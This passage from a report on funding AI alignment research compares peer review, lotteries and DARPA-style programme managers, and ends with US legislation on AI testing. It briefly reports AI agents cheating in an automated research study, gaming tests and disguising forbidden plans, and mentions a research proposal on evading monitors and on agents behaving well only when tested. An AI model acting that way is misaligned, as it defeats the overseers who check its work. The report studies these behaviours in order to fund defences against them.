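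Specialists' harshness seems to conflict with a more common fear, that they favour their friends. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li examined nearly 100,000 NIH applications, including rejected ones. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. To judge the quality of funded and rejected applications in the same way, Li traced papers that appeared so soon after the review that the grant could hardly have paid for them.

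Applicants to NIH with close colleagues on the review panel had a better chance of funding than their work alone would explain. But those colleagues were also better at telling strong work from weak. Their knowledge helped slightly more than their favouritism hurt, so a rule removing them all would have made NIH's choices a little worse.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close reviewers were to a subject, while Li measured something more like how close they were to a person's work. A reviewer can be strict about a field in general but generous to the people in it whose papers they rely on.

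Truman complained in 1947 that members of a science foundation would be judging their own universities. Li's result suggests that such conflicts do harm, but that avoiding them does too. The balance could be different in alignment, where a handful of groups might supply most of the reviewers and most of the applicants, and some reviewers have ties to frontier labs.

### How well experts judge safety research

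Nearly all this evidence comes from medicine and other established fields. The most direct evidence on safety research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The researchers wanted to test whether AI models can judge research proposals, so they first had to find out how well people can. They began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out questions that might have inspired these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. One new proposal was to study whether an AI agent could evade its monitors more easily if it noticed side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

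This produced 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5 and noted their confidence. Four researchers assessed each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, when two researchers each preferred one of two proposals, they agreed 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

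Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and better briefing papers could fix the last two problems. The first two are harder to fix because they reflect uncertainty about how AI systems will behave and what research on them is for.

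As with the NIH panels, discussion alone did not produce wider agreement. After discussion, researchers agreed with people from the other pair only 49 percent of the time. Agreement rose only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59 to 68 percent. A funder could use this finding cheaply by asking reviewers how sure they are and giving less weight to the scores they are less sure of.

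Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores matched the first researcher's preference about 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 percent of the time, and the others did no better than chance, with the lowest at about 41 percent.

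The filtering behind the 77 percent removed the close calls, which are what a panel has to settle near a cut-off, so the figure is not the accuracy of a typical panel. The 53 percent is more realistic in that respect, but it is probably too low for a real competition. The proposals all came from one AI system and had survived several rounds of selection, so they may have been unusually similar in quality. The researchers also had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and a reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that this was too short for a considered opinion.

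The sample was also small, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. More importantly, nobody carried out the projects, so the experiment measured whether experts agree with each other but could not show whether the proposals they liked would have led to safer AI.

In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that either was machine-written. Two proposals are a small sample, but a fund that receives hundreds of machine-written outlines could find it hard to filter them out by quality alone.

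Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance at judging proposals. With only 92 pairs, guessing could give a score anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent, so a score somewhat below 50 percent does not necessarily mean that a model judges proposals worse than chance.

AI models do much better when an experiment has a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed problems in AI research and compared how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. But the problems were already chosen, and choosing problems is most of what a grant panel does. For now, a fund short of reviewers could sensibly use AI to catch misreadings and find earlier work, and leave the scoring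 to people.

### Funding people, or drawing lots

If nobody can judge proposals very precisely, a funder could judge scientists instead. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, chooses biomedical scientists and lets them decide what to study. Its investigators now get seven years of renewable support. When economists studied the results, the term was five years, and the institute was fairly forgiving of failed projects at the first review. NIH grants are tied to a particular project and are usually shorter.

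*Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared 73 of these investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After their appointment, the investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations. They moved into new topics more often. They also had more flops, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

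The institute did not choose its investigators at random, so it may have picked people who were about to do great work anyway. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but they could not adjust for everything the selectors knew. The investigators also got more generous support, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from freedom and how much from money.

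An alignment fund would have difficulty copying this. The institute picks from scientists with long records in a mature field, and few people have such a record in alignment. A fund that backed only proven alignment researchers would miss the mathematicians and economists it is trying to attract. But it could choose newcomers by their record in their own subject and give them five years. The Alignment Project's awards last only 6 to 24 months.

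Funders can also accept the noise in reviewers' judgments and use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws winners at random from the middle group, perhaps after funding a few outstanding proposals directly. Biocompare reported that the NIH experiment led to a recommendation for such a system. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for exploratory grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when reviewers cannot choose between proposals.

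The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022. It has since reported more applications and more awards to researchers from ethnic minorities and to a wider range of universities. These comparisons are with earlier years, so other changes may have contributed, and they don't measure the quality of the winners' research.

A lottery discards some of the information in reviewers' scores. In the example with 100 proposals and three reviewers each, funding the ten highest scores captures about four of the ten best proposals, while drawing ten winners from the twenty highest scores would capture about three. In exchange, the lottery would reduce the effect of favouritism and of the bias against novel ideas, at least among proposals that reached the draw. It would save reviewers little time, because they would still have to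 read every proposal first.

A lottery is politically awkward. Truman wanted a full-time official who could take responsibility for each award, and no official can explain to Congress why one university won a draw and another lost. An official who chooses between two nearly equal proposals can give an explanation that sounds better, though the choice is not much easier to justify.

The best argument for a new fund to use a lottery may be that it would help the fund measure the effect of its grants. Li and Agha could not say what the projects NIH rejected would have achieved, because NIH did not reject them at random. If AISI had chosen the last 20 of its 60 awards by lottery from 40 proposals that its reviewers could not rank, the 20 winners and 20 losers would have differed only by chance. By following both groups for a few years, AISI could have learned how much difference its grants made.

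## Choosing projects through mission agencies

A funder that distrusts both panels and lotteries can hire one expert and let that person choose. Mission agencies, which fund research to reach a stated practical goal, often work this way. The best known is DARPA, the US defence research agency, which funded early work on the internet and satellite navigation. Several other agencies have copied its methods, and one has kept records good enough to test how well those methods work.

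### How the DARPA model works

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years each. A manager designs a research programme, chooses its projects and steers them. Managers may ask outside experts for advice but do not have to follow it. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how this works at ARPA-E, an agency for high-risk energy research that Congress modelled on DARPA and first funded in 2009.

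ARPA-E appoints its managers for three years. They cannot make a career at the agency, so they have little reason to build up a record of safe choices. Each new manager first looks for a technical goal that would matter if somebody reached it. In 2010, a battery system for an electric car typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. One manager set a target of $250 per kilowatt-hour and a minimum energy per kilogram, and the agency invited proposals.

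Applicants first sent short concept papers, and the agency encouraged some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts scored these, and the applicants could reply to the criticism. The manager then recommended a set of projects to the agency's director, who nearly always accepts such recommendations. ARPA-E chose nine of the 74 full proposals. Some teams in the programme worked on new electrode materials, others on cheaper manufacturing, and others on batteries without lithium. A manager funds rival approaches on purpose, because the programme succeeds if any one reaches the target.

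Each team then agrees on milestones with the agency. If a team misses them, the manager can change the plan, cut the budget or recommend ending the project.

An alignment programme could copy these steps. Suppose a manager wants a dependable way to catch coding agents that game their tests. One team might look for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, another might monitor the agent's written reasoning, and a third might train a second model to inspect the finished code. After a year, each team would have to catch 80 percent of the cheats in programs it had never seen, while wrongly accusing no more than 1 percent of honest agents. The imaginary scientist with the $600,000 proposal could join as one of these teams, but would have much less freedom than under an NSF grant.

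### The conditions it needs

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits only research that meets three conditions. First, the research needs a mission against which the manager can judge projects. Second, the technology should be young. Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits, and the model works best near the start of this S-shaped curve, when a modest sum is enough to find out whether a new approach deserves more. Third, some obstacle must be keeping good ideas from the people who could develop them, since otherwise private investors would probably already be funding the work.

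The agency needs unusual freedom to recruit managers quickly and let them choose projects without a committee's approval. The law that created ARPA-E lets its director hire people "without regard to the civil service laws".

Alignment meets most of these conditions. It has a mission, its methods are new, and ideas don't spread easily between universities and the labs that hold the strongest models. It is less clear that an agency could recruit the right managers. A manager has to understand frontier models well enough to overrule reviewers, and people who can do that can get well-paid jobs in the labs. A mediocre manager would also do more damage than a mediocre member of a peer-review panel, because nobody could outvote the manager.

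### Managers against reviewers

ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers but lets its managers ignore them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the managers' choices with those a panel would have made by ranking proposals by score. They examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. For each programme, they set a score cutoff that would have selected as many proposals as the managers funded. If the managers funded nine projects, the cutoff was the ninth-highest score.

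Of the 165 projects completed by the end of 2015, 55 percent had scored below the line. That share would have been zero if managers had followed the average scores and about 69 percent if they had picked at random, so managers often departed from the reviewers' scores but did not disregard them.

The program managers tended to fund proposals that at least one reviewer loved, and did not seem to mind if another reviewer disliked them. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative" than others with the same average score. Boudreau and colleagues found in an experiment that reviewers mark down novel ideas, and a manager who looks for one enthusiastic reviewer can partly correct for this.

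The low-scoring projects performed about as well as the rest. Across all 165 projects, 45 percent led to a publication, 42 percent to a patent application, and 32 percent to some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. After adjusting for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award, Goldstein and Kearney estimated that low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication. But the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely, which is too wide to show that the two groups were equal. Publications and patents are also only early signs of whether a new battery will ever be used in cars.

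The larger problem is that ARPA-E never funded the high-scoring proposals its managers rejected, so nobody knows what those would have achieved. Perhaps the managers saw merit that the reviewers had missed. Or perhaps the scores did little to distinguish proposals of similar quality, as with the best NIH applications, and a lottery would have done just as well. The study shows that managers chose a different and more adventurous set of projects than a panel would have, but not whether that set was better.

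Goldstein and Kearney began this work as consultants to the National Academies on their assessment of ARPA-E. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. They disclose both facts and draw careful conclusions, but independent researchers have not yet repeated the analysis elsewhere.

### How often managers end projects

ARPA-E's managers have a duty to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). But the agency has rarely terminated projects. Its acting director said in early 2014 that it had ended 18 of the 362 funded by then, or 5 percent, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*.

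*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E managers changed projects frequently, especially the timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Most public research programmes intervene less. ARPA-E's changes added time and money on average. Among the 165 completed projects, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

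Projects that managers had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up the same size, which suggests that managers generally cut the weaker ones. The cuts themselves may also have caused some of the difference, for instance if a researcher left after hearing that the money would run out early.

For alignment, the power to adjust a project may matter more than the power to end it. If a lab releases agents that cheat in a new way, a manager can respond the next week by telling a team to test its method on them. Under a conventional grant, the team might still be following a plan that reviewers approved two years earlier.

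### Long-term results

The internet and the few other famous successes that supporters cite are poor evidence for the DARPA model, because the agency has paid for a huge number of projects and most people have never heard of the ones that failed. Its managers may also have chosen well at a time when almost any generous funder of computing would have paid for something important. Most studies of DARPA are case studies, and Goldstein and Kearney say theirs was the first quantitative study of how individual discretion affects a funding agency's choices.

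*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention funded by OSRD, Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, to study what happened to the places where inventors did the work. The spending helped create clusters of technology firms across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because researchers and firms benefit from being near each other.

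Gross and Sampat's study of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development is good evidence that a large burst of mission-directed research can have lasting effects. But they measured the funding's effect on particular places and had no comparable programme in which different people chose the projects. An equally large programme run by peer review might have created similar technology clusters.

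*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to comparing funders. The researchers followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money and compared them with 1,262 other clean-technology start-ups. The 2010 winners patented at twice the rate of similar firms. According to UMass Amherst, start-ups funded by other government programmes had no such advantage.

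The business results were weaker. ARPA-E's start-ups did better than applicants it rejected, but Goldstein and colleagues found no significant difference between them and other clean-technology start-ups. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university research the agency sponsored.

The higher patenting rate could have several causes. ARPA-E's managers may have picked firms that were already more inventive, or they may have helped firms after the award. The agency also wanted riskier technology than other programmes did, and new technology gives a firm more to patent. A sample of 25 firms is too small to separate these explanations. Goldstein warned, in a statement from the University of Cambridge, that there is "no evidence to suggest this model would work well" for funding science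 in general.

### Who names the topic

A manager can also give too much direction. The US Air Force in effect tested this by buying research from small firms in two ways at once. In its conventional competitions, officials asked for something specific, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

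*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. Three government evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above the cut-off should therefore be much like firms just below it, apart from having won, so if the winners later do better, the award is probably the reason. This comparison makes the design stronger than those of the ARPA-E studies.

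Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by about 11 percentage points. The military can put the technology to use only through such contracts. An open award also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by about 9. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did appear to raise the chance of winning more awards from the small-business programme, which is meant to lead firms to larger contracts, but this result was less certain.

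The difference is striking because the conventional awards were about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for the open ones. But firms that applied to the open competition were more often in places such as Silicon Valley and more likely to have raised venture capital already, so perhaps they made better use of an award.

Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways. Among 507 firms that had tried the conventional competition before entering the open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. They also compared conventional topics with each other, measuring how specific each topic was by how varied its proposals were. Winning on the less specific topics led to more patents and more widely cited ones. The venture capital result held up less well in these tests, so the kind of firm that applied probably explains more of it.

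The Air Force officials seem to have lacked knowledge that the firms had. An official can describe a better coating only after recognizing that coatings are the problem. A start-up may have a product that solves a problem the official had not noticed or had assumed nobody could solve. An open competition lets the firm bring that knowledge to the Air Force. This argument is similar to Polanyi's about scientists, but the evidence for it is much better.

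The study isolates the effect of who chose the question, because government evaluators, sometimes the same people, judged the proposals in both competitions using the same criteria. It does not show that officials are bad at choosing projects or that agencies should have no goals. Firms in the open competition still had to find a use for their technology in the Air Force. Howell and colleagues note that the US Energy Department's small-business grants, with broad topics such as geothermal energy, produced good results in earlier research. A call for "better ways to detect deception in AI agents" would be closer to those grants than to the Air Force's call for aircraft coatings. A call that named the algorithm would have the same problem as the Air Force's narrow calls, whether an agency or a legislature wrote it.

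This may not apply to alignment. The Air Force firms were developing products for which the military could become a very large customer, while a mathematician with a new theory of oversight has no such customer. Open competitions may also work best when applicants know what the user needs, and many newcomers to alignment do not yet know which of their ideas would help.

### Alignment problems with a measure

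A programme manager must be able to tell whether a team has met its milestone. Managers in the battery programme could weigh a battery and calculate its cost. Progress on some alignment problems is now nearly as easy to measure.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and exploiting a proxy for a goal, as test-gaming agents do. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small AI model, ran the training and shared their scores. Three to five public tests measured progress on each failure, and the agents could not succeed by making the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

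The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

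These agents worked in a setup like a small DARPA programme, with a fixed target, parallel teams and constant measurement. Some of the results are relevant to what a human manager would need to do.

When agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A manager who set a single benchmark as the milestone could therefore pay for a model that had only learned to pass that benchmark.

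Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

Without direction, the competing teams of agents mostly converged on one method for each failure. For flattery, 98 percent of their proposals were to retrain the model on its own more honest answers. The teams still improved, but a manager who wanted several approaches would have had to require them.

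A monitoring system and a second review found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. Human teams under pressure to meet a milestone might be tempted to cheat in similar ways, so a manager should keep some tests secret.

Measurable problems suit the DARPA model best, but they may also need public money least. Anthropic researchers and fellows took part in this study. In a further experiment, they had one Claude model create training data for an early version of a stronger one. After about 60 hours, the stronger model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A lab that can fix known faults this quickly has good reason to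 do so without a grant.

### Alignment problems without a measure

Some of the most important questions have no agreed test. If AI systems start to design their own successors, for example, people will want to know whether the safety arguments those systems produce are sound. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that alignment research done by AI agents could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. They argue that this could happen even if the agents doing the research were not trying to sabotage it.

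A programme manager would face the same difficulty with human teams. One example is research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The manager could require that judges pick the correct answer 90 percent of the time on a set of physics questions. Scoring this requires someone who knows the answers, but the purpose of debate is to supervise AI systems on questions nobody can answer. A team could therefore meet every milestone without showing that debate works on those questions.

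The manager would then have to rely on judgement, and the expert reviewers in the *TASTE* experiment agreed with each other little more often than chance. One person might judge better, but the agency would have no quick way to find out. Milestones could even do harm here if they pushed researchers towards whatever part of the problem was easiest to score.

One partial solution is for one team to train a model to pursue a hidden goal while others compete to find it. The manager would know the answer, so the contest would have a clear winner. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in training. A programme could also focus mainly on producing better tests. Chen and colleagues suggest research on predicting which new failures stronger models will show, and on turning a few examples of a failure into a realistic test. These are reasonable goals for a three-year programme,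 and many other researchers could use the results.

Theory is harder to fit into the mission-agency model. A mathematician who needs five years to find out whether a concept makes sense would do better with long, flexible support like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's than with quarterly reviews.

Even measurable work may slow down as failures become more complex. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes. If a failure appears only after an AI agent has worked on a project for several days, testing each idea will take far longer, and a manager serving a short term may see only a few rounds of results.

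### Safeguarded AI

Britain has already applied the model to AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government based on DARPA, gave its programme director David Dalrymple £59 million for Safeguarded AI. The programme aimed to let people use powerful AI in critical systems with mathematical guarantees about how the AI would behave.

For an electricity grid, for example, engineers might write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen, such as overloading a major line. An AI system would then propose a plan for running the grid, with a proof that the plan would stay within those limits in the model. A separate and much simpler program would check the proof. If the proof failed, the grid would go back to its ordinary controls. The proof would apply only to the model, so it would not help if a storm damaged a line in a way the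 engineers had left out.

The original programme had three strands. Mathematicians and computer scientists would build the languages and tools for writing such models, another group would develop AI that could use them, and industrial teams would try the approach on real problems. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan for a separate effort to build the specialised AI. General-purpose models were improving quickly, and the agency decided it would achieve more by extending the mathematical tools for other people's AI systems to use.

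The DARPA model is supposed to make this kind of decision easier. A programme director saw that the field had changed and redirected money within months, whereas a panel might have waited for the next round of applications. But researchers had already prepared for work that ARIA then decided not to fund. It is too early to say whether the change was right, and it would be hard to prove because nobody will run the original plan for comparison.

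Safeguarded AI also depended heavily on one person's view of the problem. Many alignment researchers doubt that anyone can write a mathematical model good enough to cover the harms they worry about. A panel of them might never have approved the programme, and supporters of the DARPA model could count that as an advantage of the model. But if the sceptics are right, Britain will have spent more than twice the Alignment Project's entire budget on tools with a narrower use than it hoped.

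### DARPA's own programmes

DARPA's recent work on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended, has mostly concerned military reliability. Its AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will succeed or fail. SABER, which began in 2025, develops teams and tools to attack the AI in military systems so that the armed forces can find weaknesses before an enemy does. In 2026 the agency started CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning to produce systems whose conclusions people can check.

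These programmes have the features that make the model work. The armed forces are an obvious customer, and a team can show that it has fooled a drone's vision system or correctly predicted a failure. The programmes overlap with alignment wherever a system does something its operators did not intend. But a drone that misidentifies a repainted truck has made a mistake and is not concealing it. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses a different problem, which the methods that work for the drone may not catch.

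If DARPA led the research that the White House's AI Action Plan proposes, its managers would need to recruit people who study that second problem and avoid defining alignment as whatever the armed forces can test. A civilian agency would have more freedom to study harms to the public, but it would have to find another customer for the results. The frontier labs are the most obvious candidates.

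## What legislators decide

Only Congress can increase DARPA's budget, though the agency's programme managers can end failing projects early. Congress can also direct research in other ways, from creating an agency to stopping one kind of grant.

### The tools, from broad to narrow

| Tool | What Congress could do with it for alignment research | Does it bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an agency | Set up a public body for alignment and define its powers | Yes |
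| Setting the budget | Fix the total, and minimums or maximums for parts of it | Yes, for amounts in the law |
| Naming topics in law | Require work on interpretability, for example | Yes, but the agency decides how |
| Instructions in committee reports | Ask NSF to pay more attention to AI agents | No, unless a law adopts them |
| Earmarks | Give a named university $2 million for a safety laboratory | Yes, if the law refers to the list |
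| Bans | Forbid spending on a kind of research | Yes |
| Hearings | Make officials explain their choices in public | No |

Congress rarely creates a research agency, so in most years the budget matters most. For 2027 the White House requested $3.96 billion for NSF, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress provided for 2026. The House bill offers $7 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, a consortium of social science associations. A spending law can also reserve money for a specific purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), sets aside at least $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties on Chinese goods. If Congress passed the same wording for alignment research, an agency that spent less than the set amount would break the law.

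Instructions in committee reports are weaker than those in statutes. Appropriators publish a report with each spending bill to explain the amounts and tell agencies how they want the money used. For 2026, agencies had to treat the instructions in both the House and Senate reports as part of the final agreement unless that agreement noted otherwise, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). But a report is not a law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a programme for disabled children that committee reports had repeatedly mentioned, because no statute required the agency to keep it.

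Agencies usually comply anyway, since the same committees write next year's budget. Dollar amounts are especially hard for an agency to change. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, on the 2027 bill that funds NIH, treats any item with a dollar amount in a committee report as a separate budget line. An agency moving money out of such a line must submit a request and justify it in detail.

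Some of these instructions go well beyond money. House appropriators directed NSF to pause its new policies on free public access to research until the White House science office repealed a 2022 memo. Senate appropriators gave NSF percentage targets for states that win little research money, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations Bill Summary, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The targets are a milder successor to Kilgore's geographic formula.

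Congress stopped using earmarks in 2011 and brought them back in 2021. *Senate Report 119-44*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee, lists about 20 pages of them for the 2026 commerce, justice and science bill. A ban is usually a single sentence in a spending law, and it expires with that law unless Congress renews it. Congress can also restrain the executive, as it did when it temporarily blocked the administration's 2026 rule on grants.

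Hearings don't change budgets, but they put an official's reasons on record. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July 2026 lawmakers questioned the White House's senior science adviser about research cuts, and the adviser confirmed that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Legislators can use such answers when they write the next spending bill.

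### The bill on the AI testing centre

The Commerce Department set up its centre for testing AI models (CAISI) in 2023 without legislation, so a later commerce secretary could close it or change its work without asking Congress. On June 18, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, introduced a bill to establish the centre in law. The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week after it was introduced.

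The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint the centre's director. The director, working with intelligence and security officials, would have 180 days to define which AI systems matter for national or economic security. Companies could choose whether to have those systems tested. The centre could not regulate the companies, and no government could use the information they shared to regulate the activity it concerned. Every year the secretary would send Congress the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. The law would expire after five years.

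The bill would also let the secretary hire up to 15 specialists for the centre outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Frontier labs can pay far more, so even these posts might be hard to fill. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear.

Most of the named topics concern security, such as tampering with models, stealing them, or tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. The word "alignment" does not appear in the text, although interpretability does, in a list of areas where the centre would help to write standards. Committee members then added three topics by voice vote, all proposed by Democrats:

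- standards for AI agents, from Bill Foster, a former particle physicist
- research on explaining and interpreting AI systems, from Valerie Foushee
- assessments of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, from George Whitesides

These amendments name problems but don't specify methods, like the broader Air Force topics that produced more patents. An official could use any of them to justify alignment work. A rival bill, H.R. 8516, would have made that easier. It would have directed the centre to lead research on the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that publishes the text of bills.

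Members found the budget much harder to settle than the topics. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress provided at least $55 million for 2026 for AI research at NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Up to $10 million of that was for the centre, so NIST was free to give it less.

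Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the centre needed. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. In the same month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broader draft law that would authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

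Obernolte knows more about AI than almost anyone else in Congress, but could not say whether the centre needed $20 million or five times as much. That probably isn't Obernolte's fault, because the cost depends on how many models the labs submit, how much computing power the tests use, and what pay specialists will accept. Agency staff are better placed to estimate these. The bill would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study the centre's funding needs and report to Congress. Requiring an estimate before the next budget would be a simple improvement.

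Despite the unanimous vote, the House still had no vote scheduled in early August, according to Modern Action's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that by mid-September some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation, though this bill contains no regulation.

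If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then take over the majority, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Even if the bill passed, the centre would need an appropriation to receive any of the $20 million.

### What appropriators want from NSF and NIST

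The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its 2027 bill for these agencies on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NSF and NIST, along with quantum science, weather and other "strategic fields". The stated aim is American competitiveness. The committee also promises money for NSF's core research, training scientists, and the part of NSF that develops new technologies.

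An NSF official could use this general support to fund research on deceptive AI agents, or just as easily on faster ways to train AI agents. The committee's financial controls are much more specific. Every agency must report immediately if a programme's costs run more than 10 percent over, and its inspector general must review how it spends grants and contracts. Such rules can reveal that a telescope costs too much, but not that an alignment project has stayed within its budget for three years and discovered nothing.

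The House Science Committee made more specific requests. In June it approved ten bills, including the AI testing bill, and *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the others. NIST would run a voluntary system for reporting faults in AI systems, and NSF would fund fellowships in trustworthy AI. An amendment to the fellowship bill supports independent testing. A national resource would provide computing power and data to researchers who cannot afford their own. These measures would make alignment research easier without selecting specific projects.

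None of the new money was certain in early December. A temporary law was funding the agencies until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally stop agencies from starting new programmes, so if NSF had planned to start an alignment programme in October, its applicants would still have been waiting.

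### What lobbying and earmarks buy

When legislators name a research topic, they may be responding to a danger that scientists have overlooked or to whoever lobbied them. Medicine provides the best evidence on this, because patient groups have lobbied Congress for decades and NIH keeps good records.

In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied groups that lobby for research on rare diseases. Lobbying was associated with more mentions of a disease in the committee reports on NIH's budget. These mentions usually encouraged NIH to study the disease and had no legal force, but they were associated with more NIH funding for it. The results suggest that such mentions can shift research funds, though Hegde and Sampat could not rule out every other explanation. They tried to account for how much harm each disease caused and how promising the science was,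 but a group may lobby hardest just after a discovery that would have attracted money anyway.

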